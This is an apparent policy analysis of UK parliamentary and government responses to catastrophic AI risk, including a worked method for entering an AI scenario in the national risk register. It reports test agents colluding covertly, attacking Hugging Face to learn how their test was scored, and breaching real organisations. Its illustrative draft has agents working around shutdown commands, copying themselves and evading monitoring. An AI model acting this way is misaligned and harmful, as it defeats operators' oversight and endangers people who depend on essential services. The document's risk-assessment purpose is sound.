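Peers described three main routes to catastrophe, but wrote no worst-case scenario for any of them. A model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical weapon, though the attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Future models could become cyber weapons that act on their own across the internet and improve themselves. A model connected to the water, gas or electricity network could also fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to fix it because they could not inspect its workings. By contrast, engineers found the software fault behind the 2014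 failure of UK air traffic control within 45 minutes.

Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for such catastrophes, although indicators for pandemics were well understood. Peers called this an "intelligence blind spot". They said it was no cause for panic but needed immediate attention.

They described existential risk as a gradual process in which governments and companies would build highly capable AI into important systems to gain an advantage, and people would then lose control, either by handing over more and more decisions or because the systems pursued goals at odds with human welfare. The chapter on this is more guarded than the summary at the front. In it, peers called the threat "highly disputed", said that there was no consensus on its long-term likelihood and hoped that concern would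 decline. The word "exaggerated" comes from the summary, which more people read. SCL, the society for technology lawyers, likewise wrote in its trade summary that "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated, though it also reported the call for mandatory tests.

### What the committee still wanted

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for more than ministers were offering. It wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with the results shared with government. It also wanted ministers to have powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, order a recall and make websites remove a dangerous model.

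At the time, ministers relied on promises from a few companies to give early access to their models, and peers thought it naive to expect this to be enough in the long term. They pointed to the turmoil over OpenAI's leadership as evidence that the people who had made such promises could be replaced overnight. The minister acknowledged that the government had no testing agreement with any Chinese firm. It was unclear what officials could do if a company released a dangerous model anyway.

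Peers acknowledged that the tests would be hard to design. The law could identify the riskiest models by their size, cost, computing power or abilities, but none of these was a perfect guide. Dr Adriano Koshiyama, a witness, warned that it would be hard to agree on a pass mark. The committee also opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new.

Peers also asked the government to publish a classification of AI risks and an AI risk register, and suggested aligning it with the NSRA. They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how AI engineering might lead to catastrophe. Campaigners for extreme-risk assessment could have supported both requests, even though the committee that made them thought the government was too preoccupied with safety.

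### Unlikely within three years

The committee's argument has four premises: catastrophe was unlikely in the period that mattered, focusing on it drew attention away from nearer harms, large companies could exploit the alarm to shut out competitors, and a country preoccupied with danger would miss the economic benefits. The first premise is the most important, because the others matter much less if a catastrophe is reasonably likely.

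The claim that catastrophic AI risk was overstated rested on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. Professor Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute thought current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those such a risk would require. Professor Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but called them "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not be certain that fixing this would take more than 20 years.

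The committee's confidence about timing is hard to reconcile with its concern about the blind spot. If nobody has indicators that would show a catastrophe approaching, the absence of warning signs is weak evidence that none is coming. Peers had also accepted that leaps in ability were difficult to forecast. They could reasonably say that most experts thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years, but they had less reason to be "almost certain" about anything later.

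The peers also used terms from the intelligence analysts' scale ("almost certain", "highly likely" and "remote chance") inconsistently. If existential catastrophe is "highly likely" not to happen within ten years, then it is highly unlikely to happen, which on that scale means a chance of 5–25%. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, the chance over five years would be about 2.5–13%, enough for a likelihood score of 3 or 4 out of 5. Peers can hardly have meant this, since the same paragraph calls the chance "remote", which on that scale is below 5%. The inconsistency shows how little their judgement that the risk was exaggerated rests on any estimate of probability.

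Even if the first premise is sound, the risk may still be worth assessing. Most events in the register, including pandemics, are unlikely in any given period. The committee defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, which is also the register's threshold for the maximum impact score. A risk that is "not likely within three years" but could kill thousands is a normal candidate for the NSRA.

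The Lords committee's judgement on catastrophes covers three years, while officials assess malicious acts over two years and accidents over five. It therefore covers the whole period over which officials would score a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, but only part of the period for an accident in which an AI system escapes control.

Peers accepted that catastrophic risks needed assessment, but for existential risks they said only that the government had a duty to "monitor all eventualities". They discussed loss of control mainly as an existential risk, which left a gap for less severe incidents. If an AI system evaded its operators and disabled part of the power grid, killing several thousand people, an official looking for guidance would find only fragments under cyber weapons and infrastructure failure. If officials associate loss of control only with human extinction, they may never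 consider the smaller incidents that emergency planners could prepare for.

### Distraction, capture and lost opportunity

The evidence for distraction came from government decisions in 2023. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build British capability in AI and encourage the use of safe models. In July it disbanded the AI Council, whose job included promoting the use of AI. In September it renamed the taskforce to emphasise the most advanced models and disbanded the advisory board of its data ethics centre. In November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

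More immediate harms did suffer from neglect. The equality regulator had no specialists in AI governance and little money for legal action. When regulators gave evidence in November 2023, they did not know what had become of the central support teams, which ministers had promised them in March and which had 23 staff.

However, peers did not establish that the work on catastrophe had caused this neglect. The minister said he had disbanded the advisory bodies because he wanted more agility, and the Chief Scientific Adviser thought the work had remained balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. The spending figures do not show a retreat from opportunity either. The AI Safety Institute had about £400 million until the end of the decade, while the government had announced £1.4 billion for computing facilities in 2023 alone. The committee had stronger evidence about ministers' attention and public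 statements than about spending.

The two kinds of risk also overlap. Better defences against ordinary cyber attacks would help against an AI-driven one, and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous biological material would hinder attackers whether or not they used a chatbot. Assessment is also cheap, as Ord's proposed AI unit would have cost £260,000 a year. The committee's point is stronger against a government that makes extreme risk its main public message on AI than against one that asks a few officials to write a scenario.

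The committee used "regulatory capture" to mean that officials might come to serve the companies they were supposed to regulate. This could happen through lobbying, or because officials lacked technical knowledge and depended on a narrow group of outside experts. If large developers persuaded ministers that only a licensed few could build AI safely, smaller companies and makers of freely available models would be at a disadvantage. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on "speculative claims of AI risk".

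This is a serious concern about licensing, and peers were right to ask who benefits. They also acknowledged that some organisations might have an interest in playing risk down. An investor in AI start-ups, for example, has a reason to prefer fewer rules. The committee proposed open consultation on technical standards, systematic challenge to policy and more transparency about conflicts of interest. None of these requires the government to stop examining catastrophic risk. An assessment written by a government department and reviewed by an independent panel would reduce officials' dependence on company claims, as long as industry did not choose the panel.

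In discussing lost opportunity, the committee argued that AI safety expertise depends on having an AI industry. Dr Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told it that people often learn AI safety skills by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards if it did not develop and use AI. Peers recalled the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor car waving a flag, but also noted that drivers did not have to wear seatbelts until 1983, nearly a century after seatbelts were invented.

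Both examples concern rules on how people use a technology. A badly designed licence could slow a start-up, but an NSRA entry places duties only on officials. The fourth premise is a reason to be careful about regulation, including the committee's own mandatory tests, but it has little bearing on whether to assess the risk. It may even support assessing it, since companies and the public are more likely to adopt a technology if they trust that the government has thought about how it could fail.

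### The Commons reports

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also examined the risks of AI, but did not call the danger exaggerated. Its inquiry covered AI as a whole, with no three-year limit. *The governance of artificial intelligence: interim report*, published in August 2023, set out twelve challenges for policymakers, including bias, privacy, copyright, employment and the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee said that if this last threat was possible, governance had to protect national security. It also asked for a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, but ministers did not include one.

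The committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, came out in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for a general election. MPs now said that the next government should be ready to legislate if existing law, regulators and voluntary commitments proved inadequate. They were worried by suggestions that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some models before release, and wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access. They also said the £10 million for regulators was clearly not enough.

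The Lords committee rated the danger lower than the MPs' final report did, but it asked for mandatory testing. The MPs wanted new law only if the voluntary approach failed. Members of both committees doubted that regulators were ready and that company promises would last. Whether politicians think fears of extinction are exaggerated is therefore a poor guide to which controls they will support.

### The insurance argument

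The government replied to the Lords committee in writing on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. The House did not debate the findings until 21 November, after Labour had taken office. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that most speakers focused on copyright, computing power and growth. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, said that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation", but repeated the call for better early warning of catastrophic risks.

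Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, gave the fullest reply to the claim that the risk was exaggerated. He thought that tight international regulation might limit the misuse of AI, but his main worry was that people would lose control of the technology. He said that a remote chance of catastrophe after the next three years was little comfort to anyone who hoped to live longer than that. He had also asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prizewinner who left Google to warn about AI, for some good news, and Hinton replied that it was a good time to be 76.

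Strasburger argued that there is no second chance with existential risk, so even a low probability justifies paying to reduce it. He quoted Lord Rees, who had compared the expense to fire insurance and said that a potentially devastating event was worth "a substantial premium to safeguard against it". He also observed that the committee had given existential risk seven paragraphs out of 259, which suggested to him that it had not taken the risk very seriously.

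The count is correct but slightly unfair. Peers spent another thirteen paragraphs on catastrophic risk, six on the uncontrolled spread of powerful models and eleven on mandatory testing, which brings the total to 37, or about one in seven. They had also chosen to look only three years ahead. A better criticism is that they dismissed the concern in their summary after examining it so briefly.

The spending Strasburger had in mind is more like fitting smoke alarms than buying home insurance, because insurance pays out after a fire and nobody would be left to collect after human extinction. Fitting smoke alarms is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. *Future Proof* had justified the cost of its risk-management reform in the same way.

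A sceptic can object that this reasoning would justify almost any expense against even a far-fetched danger, as long as the possible loss is everything. The answer is to estimate the danger's probability and how much a given measure would reduce it. The insurance argument therefore makes a much stronger case for assessing the risk than for any particular level of spending.

Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished its work, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but said that the possibility of extinction still needed a regulatory response. Lord Griffiths, who was a member during the inquiry and dissented early on, said that the committee's specialist adviser, Professor Michael Wooldridge, had urged members to focus on the positive and not dwell on the negatives. An adviser may properly give that advice, but it is awkward for a committee that told the government to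 guard against groupthink.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He quoted Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasted his view with Hinton's. He said a central AI risk function in government was monitoring, assessing and preparing for AI risks, and in the long term would have to consider whether "autonomous harm" might emerge. He did not say whether any department had written a scenario for it, or what the government was doing to prevent it, which was what Strasburger had asked. Vallance also promised binding requirements for the few companies with the most advanced models, while calling the voluntary approach to safety testing "the correct one".

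### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The committee's three-year period ends in early February 2027, so most of its forecasts can be judged. Several have held up well. Peers expected openly available models to spread without overtaking the best closed ones. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its intelligence index, and Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its own open model. Peers also expected AI to automate some of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, although no outsider has verified this.

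They were also right to doubt that voluntary commitments would last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Britain still had no law requiring safety tests, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models.

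Other judgements now look mistaken. Peers expected language models to strengthen existing criminals at first, rather than introduce new kinds of risk. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No criminal was directing them, and the attack appeared to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Nothing suggests that any of these incidents came close to the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, but they are small examples of AI systems acting outside human oversight.

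The limitation that Russell described has also become less severe. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. The tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and completing them falls far short of planning against human resistance. Still, a witness who said in 2023 that models lacked long-term planning would have to qualify that statement now.

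Peers had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew, but it has not. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Someone worried about regulatory capture could see this as two market leaders trying to protect their position, but that explains less well why OpenAI, according to Reuters, shelved the planned public release of a new model the same month after internal safety tests.

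The blind spot has narrowed, mostly through the companies' own work. OpenAI now defines a "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and in September it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it. Peers wanted roughly this kind of warning indicator, but they asked a public body to publish it. The evidence on biological weapons remains thin. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

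The central forecast, that no AI catastrophe would kill thousands of people in the UK within three years, has so far been correct. This is only weak evidence about how large the risk was. If one expert had put the chance at 10% and another at 1%, the first would have given a 90% chance of no catastrophe and the second 99%, so three years without one barely favour the second. The forecast about existential risk runs until early 2034, and a decade without a catastrophe would be only slightly more informative.

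## Writing an AI scenario that a risk register can score

Officials cannot wait for people to agree on how large the AI risk is. To enter anything in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), they need a description of an event and scores for its likelihood and impact. The request to "put AI in the register" includes neither, so somebody still has to decide what form the entry should take, describe something that could happen in the United Kingdom, and estimate the deaths, the costs and the likelihood of an event that has never occurred.

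### Three forms the entry could take

Giving AI its own scenario would require the most from the government. A lead department would have to score the scenario, list the capabilities needed for a response and state how confident it was in its figures. Under the UK Government's 2023 method, that confidence depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. Local planners would then have a specific scenario to prepare for. Choosing the lead department would be difficult, however, because an AI failure could start in a technology company and do its damage in hospitals and waterworks, which are the responsibility of other departments.

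Listing AI as a chronic risk obliges officials mainly to adjust strategy, policy and operations. AI already has this status, and ministers have cited it when MPs have asked for more. But in 2023 the UK Government acknowledged that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks, although the examples it gave, more misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, are not emergencies.

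The remaining form treats AI as a factor in existing scenarios, whose owners already have a duty to consider it. The UK Government's 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and letting less skilled people launch them. For a biological attack, the equivalent question is whether AI lets more people make the weapon. Either change would raise the attackers' capability, and so the likelihood. But each likelihood band is about five times as wide as the one below it. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 24% over two years, the likelihood score would stay at 4 and the emergency plan would not change, even though the department had done its duty.

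Officials could also put an AI scenario under an existing heading. According to the UK Government, they give a risk more than one scenario when the versions would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. The 2023 register therefore has three kinds of flood and two kinds of electricity failure. An AI version would fit well under the 2026 entry on digital resilience failure. A department is already responsible for that subject, so campaigners would only have to show that an AI failure needs a different plan.

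### Choosing an event of the right size

Many descriptions of loss of control are too vague or too extreme to score. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found that they differ even on whether people could regain control. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists, defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A drafter who adopts the report's definition has no recovery time to enter in the register.

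Stix and colleagues then placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both, and divided the range into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that American officials use for national-level events in their Strategic National Risk Assessment.
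- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They describe the boundaries as rough guides and deliberately give no likelihoods. Only the middle degree is useful for the British register, because a deviation would do too little damage to qualify and an extinction would leave nobody to carry out a recovery plan.

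The Canadian government has helped to explore a wider range of futures. On 26 March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, the organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They used these to describe five possible situations by 2030:

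| Scenario | State of AI by 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than now, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of human level, mostly controllable, with weaknesses throughout society | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
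| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity |

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected dangers and asked readers to consider what would follow "if they occurred", so they did not need to say how likely each was. That makes the scenarios useful for testing a national strategy, but they describe conditions of the whole world, while a register entry describes an event with a beginning and an end. The Precarious Precipice is the most useful setting for a British draft because it requires only advanced systems that many important services depend on, not superintelligence.

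*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, which can help a drafter get from a setting to an event. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which roughly matches the British distinction between acute and chronic risks. Officials can therefore keep AI in the chronic list while adding sudden loss of control to the register.

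### A draft, for illustration only

The scenario in the next table is an illustration that no government has written or adopted. Every figure in it is an assumption, made specific so that experts can dispute it. The scenario involves AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A supplier uses AI agents to maintain software for 150 hospitals and three water companies. The agents hold administrators' passwords and can act at night without approval. |
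| Trigger | After a faulty update, the agents treat shutdown commands as outages and work around them. |
| Spread | The agents copy themselves to customers' servers and to rented computers. Engineers clear one network, and the copies return from another. Officials take five days to trace the failures to one cause. |
| Services hit | Four million people lose piped water for ten days. The hospitals work on paper for four weeks. |
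| Deaths and casualties | 1,500 people die and 10,000 others fall ill or suffer injuries. |
| Economic cost | £12.5 billion |
| Recovery | Water returns after ten days and most hospital systems after four weeks. Engineers need six months to rebuild every affected network. |
| What the AI must be able to do | Find and exploit weaknesses in software, run on computers outside the supplier, avoid monitoring, and keep this up for weeks. |
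| What responders need | Staff who can run water plants by hand, clean backups, emergency water, specialists who can find the copies, and legal power to disconnect networks and computing services. |

The trigger is deliberately ambiguous. Stix and colleagues argue that a loss of control could start with either misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goal, or a "pure malfunction", which involves no such goal. Experts would probably disagree about which one this update had caused, but an emergency planner doesn't need to settle that because the response would be the same.

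The hazard, on the other hand, needs detail. Researchers do not yet understand well which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on where people deploy the system, which tools and connections it can reach, and what they authorise it to do. Officials can investigate all three. They can ask suppliers to hospitals and water companies whether AI agents hold administrators' passwords, and judge from the answers how close the country is to the scenario's starting conditions.

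For the event to last, the agents also have to run on a model that anyone can download and copy. If they depended on a model running on its developer's computers, the developer could cut off access within hours, and the event might shrink to a deviation. Officials would need to check details like this with the AI Security Institute (AISI). If the best downloadable models could not do what the table requires, the scenario would be premature.

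The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is only a partial precedent, because it did not show that agents can stay out of reach for weeks or disable essential services.

If delayed treatment and lost records cause two extra deaths a week in each of 150 hospitals, 1,200 people die in four weeks. The loss of water adds 300 deaths in the draft, mostly through infection and interrupted care at home. If three million people lose ten working days each, worth £250 a day, the cost is £7.5 billion. Emergency supplies and rebuilt systems add £5 billion.

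The register gives its maximum impact score of 5 to scenarios with more than 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. The draft narrowly meets both conditions. Halving its figures to 750 deaths and £6.25 billion would reduce the score to 4. An official who doubted the figure of two extra deaths a week could argue for a lower score, and the panel would have something definite to discuss.

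### Two likelihoods for the same scenario

The low score comes from Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, or about 0.5% over five years and 0.2% over two. The draft describes a far less severe failure that people could contain, which someone who accepts Ord's estimate would normally expect to be more likely. His estimate is therefore better used as a lower figure than as a best guess.

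The high score comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

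Participants rated only the risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that both took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy or rights on the scale of a whole civilisation.

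With no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyber attacks at 21%. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and every risk stayed at 5% or more. The average for misalignment, the category closest to the draft, fell by eight points to 9%, which implies about 17% without precautions.

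| Basis for the likelihood | Chance over five years | Score as an accident | Chance over two years | Score as a malicious act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's 1 in 10, spread evenly over a century | 0.5% | 2 | 0.2% | 2, on the boundary with 1 |
| Survey: the 10% that 18 risks reached | 10% | 4 | 4% | 3 |
| Survey: misalignment, no new precautions | About 17% | 4 | About 7% | 4 |
| Survey: misalignment, with precautions | 9% | 4 | About 4% | 3 |

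The two-year figures assume that the danger is the same every year. Since no person directs the attack in the draft, officials would presumably class it as an accident and use the five-year window. The attack would then score 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 2 based on Ord's estimate or 4 based on the survey. The higher likelihood would put it in the same cell as a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure, two of the most serious entries in the 2026 register.

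There is still a case for the shorter window, since AI may change as quickly as the malicious threats that officials assess over that window. The department would have to explain the choice because it could lower the score, as the table shows.

Neither estimate measures the chance of the draft scenario. If half of Ord's danger fell within the next twenty years, the chance over five years would be about 1.3%, which scores 3. The survey's figures cover every catastrophe in a category, anywhere in the world, while the draft describes one event in one country. If an event like the draft accounted for a tenth of the 17% for misalignment, its chance would be 1.7%, which also scores 3. But the draft is milder than the survey's catastrophe. Its death toll would count as "severe", the level below, and its cost falls into the gap Saeri and colleagues left between $10 billion and $100 billion.

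The financial threshold needs particular caution. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after pilot tests because some existing harms already exceeded that amount in a year. Even with the higher threshold, an expert could have given a high probability by thinking of large but ordinary losses from cybercrime, with hardly any deaths. A headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe misleads readers who picture a million deaths.

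Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no established record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their colleagues. About a fifth of the 826 people invited directly or through a colleague completed the survey. Estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, which would score 1 or 2, though the organisers used a much stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths.

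The panel also overlapped slightly with the people making the case for extreme-risk assessment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote to the British government with Ord and Mercer in 2022, is among the survey's many contributing authors. One participant could hardly shift the average, but officials should not treat the survey as fully independent of the people making that case.

Disagreement over whether a risk scores 2 or 4 need not keep it out of the register. Muncaster reports that for the 2026 entry on a widespread digital outage, officials gave a likelihood range of 1% to more than 25% and an impact range of moderate to catastrophic. They could give an AI scenario similar ranges, with a low confidence rating, and narrow them in later editions.

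### Where drafts go wrong

The most obvious problem is that officials have no past AI failures of this size from which to calculate a base rate. Asking experts for one overall probability produces the spread of estimates in the table and gives a panel little to examine. Officials could instead break the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that suppliers to essential services give AI agents the necessary access within five years, and that three further steps each have a 20% chance once the one before has happened: the agents escape control, they survive the first attempts to remove them, and the disruption reaches the scale described in the draft. The overall chance is then 0.56%, close to Ord's figure and a score of 2. If each of the three steps has a 60% chance instead, the overall chance is 15%, close to the survey's figure and a score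 of 4. These percentages are invented, but the exercise breaks the dispute about catastrophe into narrower questions. For instance, AISI could test whether agents evade removal, and regulators could survey the access that suppliers allow.

This method can also underestimate the risk. The steps depend on one another, because an agent clever enough to escape is more likely to survive removal. Multiplying the percentages as if they were independent would therefore make the event look too rare. Drafters who consider only one route to disaster will also underestimate the total probability.

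A second common mistake is to choose an impact too large for the scale. The upper limits for scores 1 to 4 are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each five times the one before. If that pattern continued, the death of everyone in the United Kingdom would score about 11. Because the scale stops at 5, an extinction scenario would get the same impact score as the 1,500 deaths in the draft, and a much lower likelihood score. Campaigners who believe that extinction is the real danger may find this frustrating, but a smaller event gives them a better chance of an entry in the register, and some of the plans for it would also reduce the larger danger.

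An AI scenario can double count risks already in the register, which includes scenarios where attacks on computers disable essential services. Professional Security, a trade publication, highlighted one in the 2023 edition, in which a cyber attack on a critical electricity system causes the total failure of the national grid. The draft leaves out electricity because an AI scenario that ended in a national blackout would largely repeat that entry. But it still overlaps with the entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure. To avoid double counting, its drafters would have to count only events that no human attacker directed, and show that these need a different plan.

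The case for a different plan is reasonable but not overwhelming. With an ordinary attacker, police can make arrests, diplomats can put pressure on a foreign government, and a criminal gang may stop if paid. None of this works on agents that nobody controls. Responders may also depend on AI tools for the repair, and would have to check those tools for the same fault. A sceptical official could answer that responders would disconnect networks, restore backups and deliver bottled water just as they would after any cyber attack. If the panel agreed with the official, a second scenario under digital resilience failure would be better than a separate entry.

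The survey's estimates can also lead to a different kind of double counting. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years if they were independent, and a campaigner could easily quote that figure. Saeri and colleagues, who did not assess the combined probability, warn against this reading. Catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated, and the categories overlap. A biological weapon made with the help of AI, for example, plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

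Finally, some scenarios give planners nothing to do, and CIGI's Rogue ASI is the clearest case. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation to prevent anyone from building uncontrollable superintelligence. They may well be right, but that is a job for diplomats and legislators before the event, and a local resilience forum would have no task to carry out. Even in the draft, local planners could not meet some of the responders' needs. Ministers would need new powers from Parliament to disconnect a computing service, a gap that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified in 2025. Exposing this gap would be useful, because the owner of the risk would have to report it.

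A draft can also be too narrow. An AI entry built only around one supplier and one faulty update could repeat the error of the influenza plans before Covid-19. The details are needed for scoring, but the resulting plan should also work if the agents belong to a bank, if a hostile state releases them, or if nobody finds out why they stopped following instructions.

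## Pressing ministers for an answer in Parliament

Members of Parliament can make ministers state a position on the record and then press them on it, though no backbencher can make a department adopt a scenario. Once the government has replied to a committee's report, the formal exchange on that report is mostly over, so members who are unhappy with the reply turn to written questions, debates, letters or a fresh inquiry. Between December 2025 and November 2026, MPs and peers used all four on AI. Ministers usually replied, but often with stock answers that would have suited many other questions.

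### A written question about the next register

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister gives the final speech and MPs cannot vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 20 February 2026 he asked the Cabinet Office a much narrower question, whether it would include AI loss-of-control scenarios in the next edition of the National Risk Register (NRR).

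Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February, and Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer. He said that officials keep every risk in the register under review so that the scenarios suit emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its own AI risk register, which covered dangers to national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

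Mohamed had asked a yes-or-no question and received neither a yes nor a no. A scenario normally describes an event, so by February 2026 officials had apparently written accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system, while ministers still told Parliament that AI belonged among the gradual risks. That may be reasonable if DSIT's scenarios might unfold over years, or if officials think the plans for cyber attacks already cover them, but Jarvis gave no reason. He also did not say whether DSIT had scored the scenarios on the national scale, whether an outside panel had challenged them, or whether the local resilience forums that would deal with the consequences had seen them. The Lords committee that examined language models had asked in 2024 for a published register of AI risks, but Jarvis did not offer to publish this one.

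The answer lets ministers tell anyone who wants an NRR entry that the government already assesses the risk elsewhere. But it also helps campaigners, because nobody in government can easily argue that loss of control is too vague to write down now that DSIT has done so.

On the same day, a member asked DSIT what assessment it had made of the adequacy of current risk modelling for the most advanced AI systems. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, answered on 5 March, in a reply that Parallel Parliament also reproduces. He said the AI Security Institute (AISI) existed to deepen understanding of the risks, worked with companies and the national security community, and would make evaluation more rigorous. He did not say whether the modelling was adequate, or mention the AI risk register that his own department kept and that Jarvis had described eight days earlier.

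In a Lords question of the same form, tabled in March, a member asked what assessment ministers had made of how having so few large cloud providers affects national resilience. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered by pointing to the competition regulator's new powers in digital markets (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Service Providers*, 2026).

### Three January debates in the Lords

Members have more time to make an argument in a debate, but the minister also has more ways to avoid it. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, held a short debate on what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. In his question, he cited a recent warning by the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. Twelve peers spoke before the minister, all within an hour, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026).

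Fairfax wanted ministers to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and champion an international agreement to ban it. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle doubted that human-level AI was close and talked about power cuts, after an outage that week had left 45,000 Berlin households without electricity.

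Two peers' questions were closer to emergency planning. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee asked the minister to set out the government's risk analysis and its plan for dealing with the risks. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

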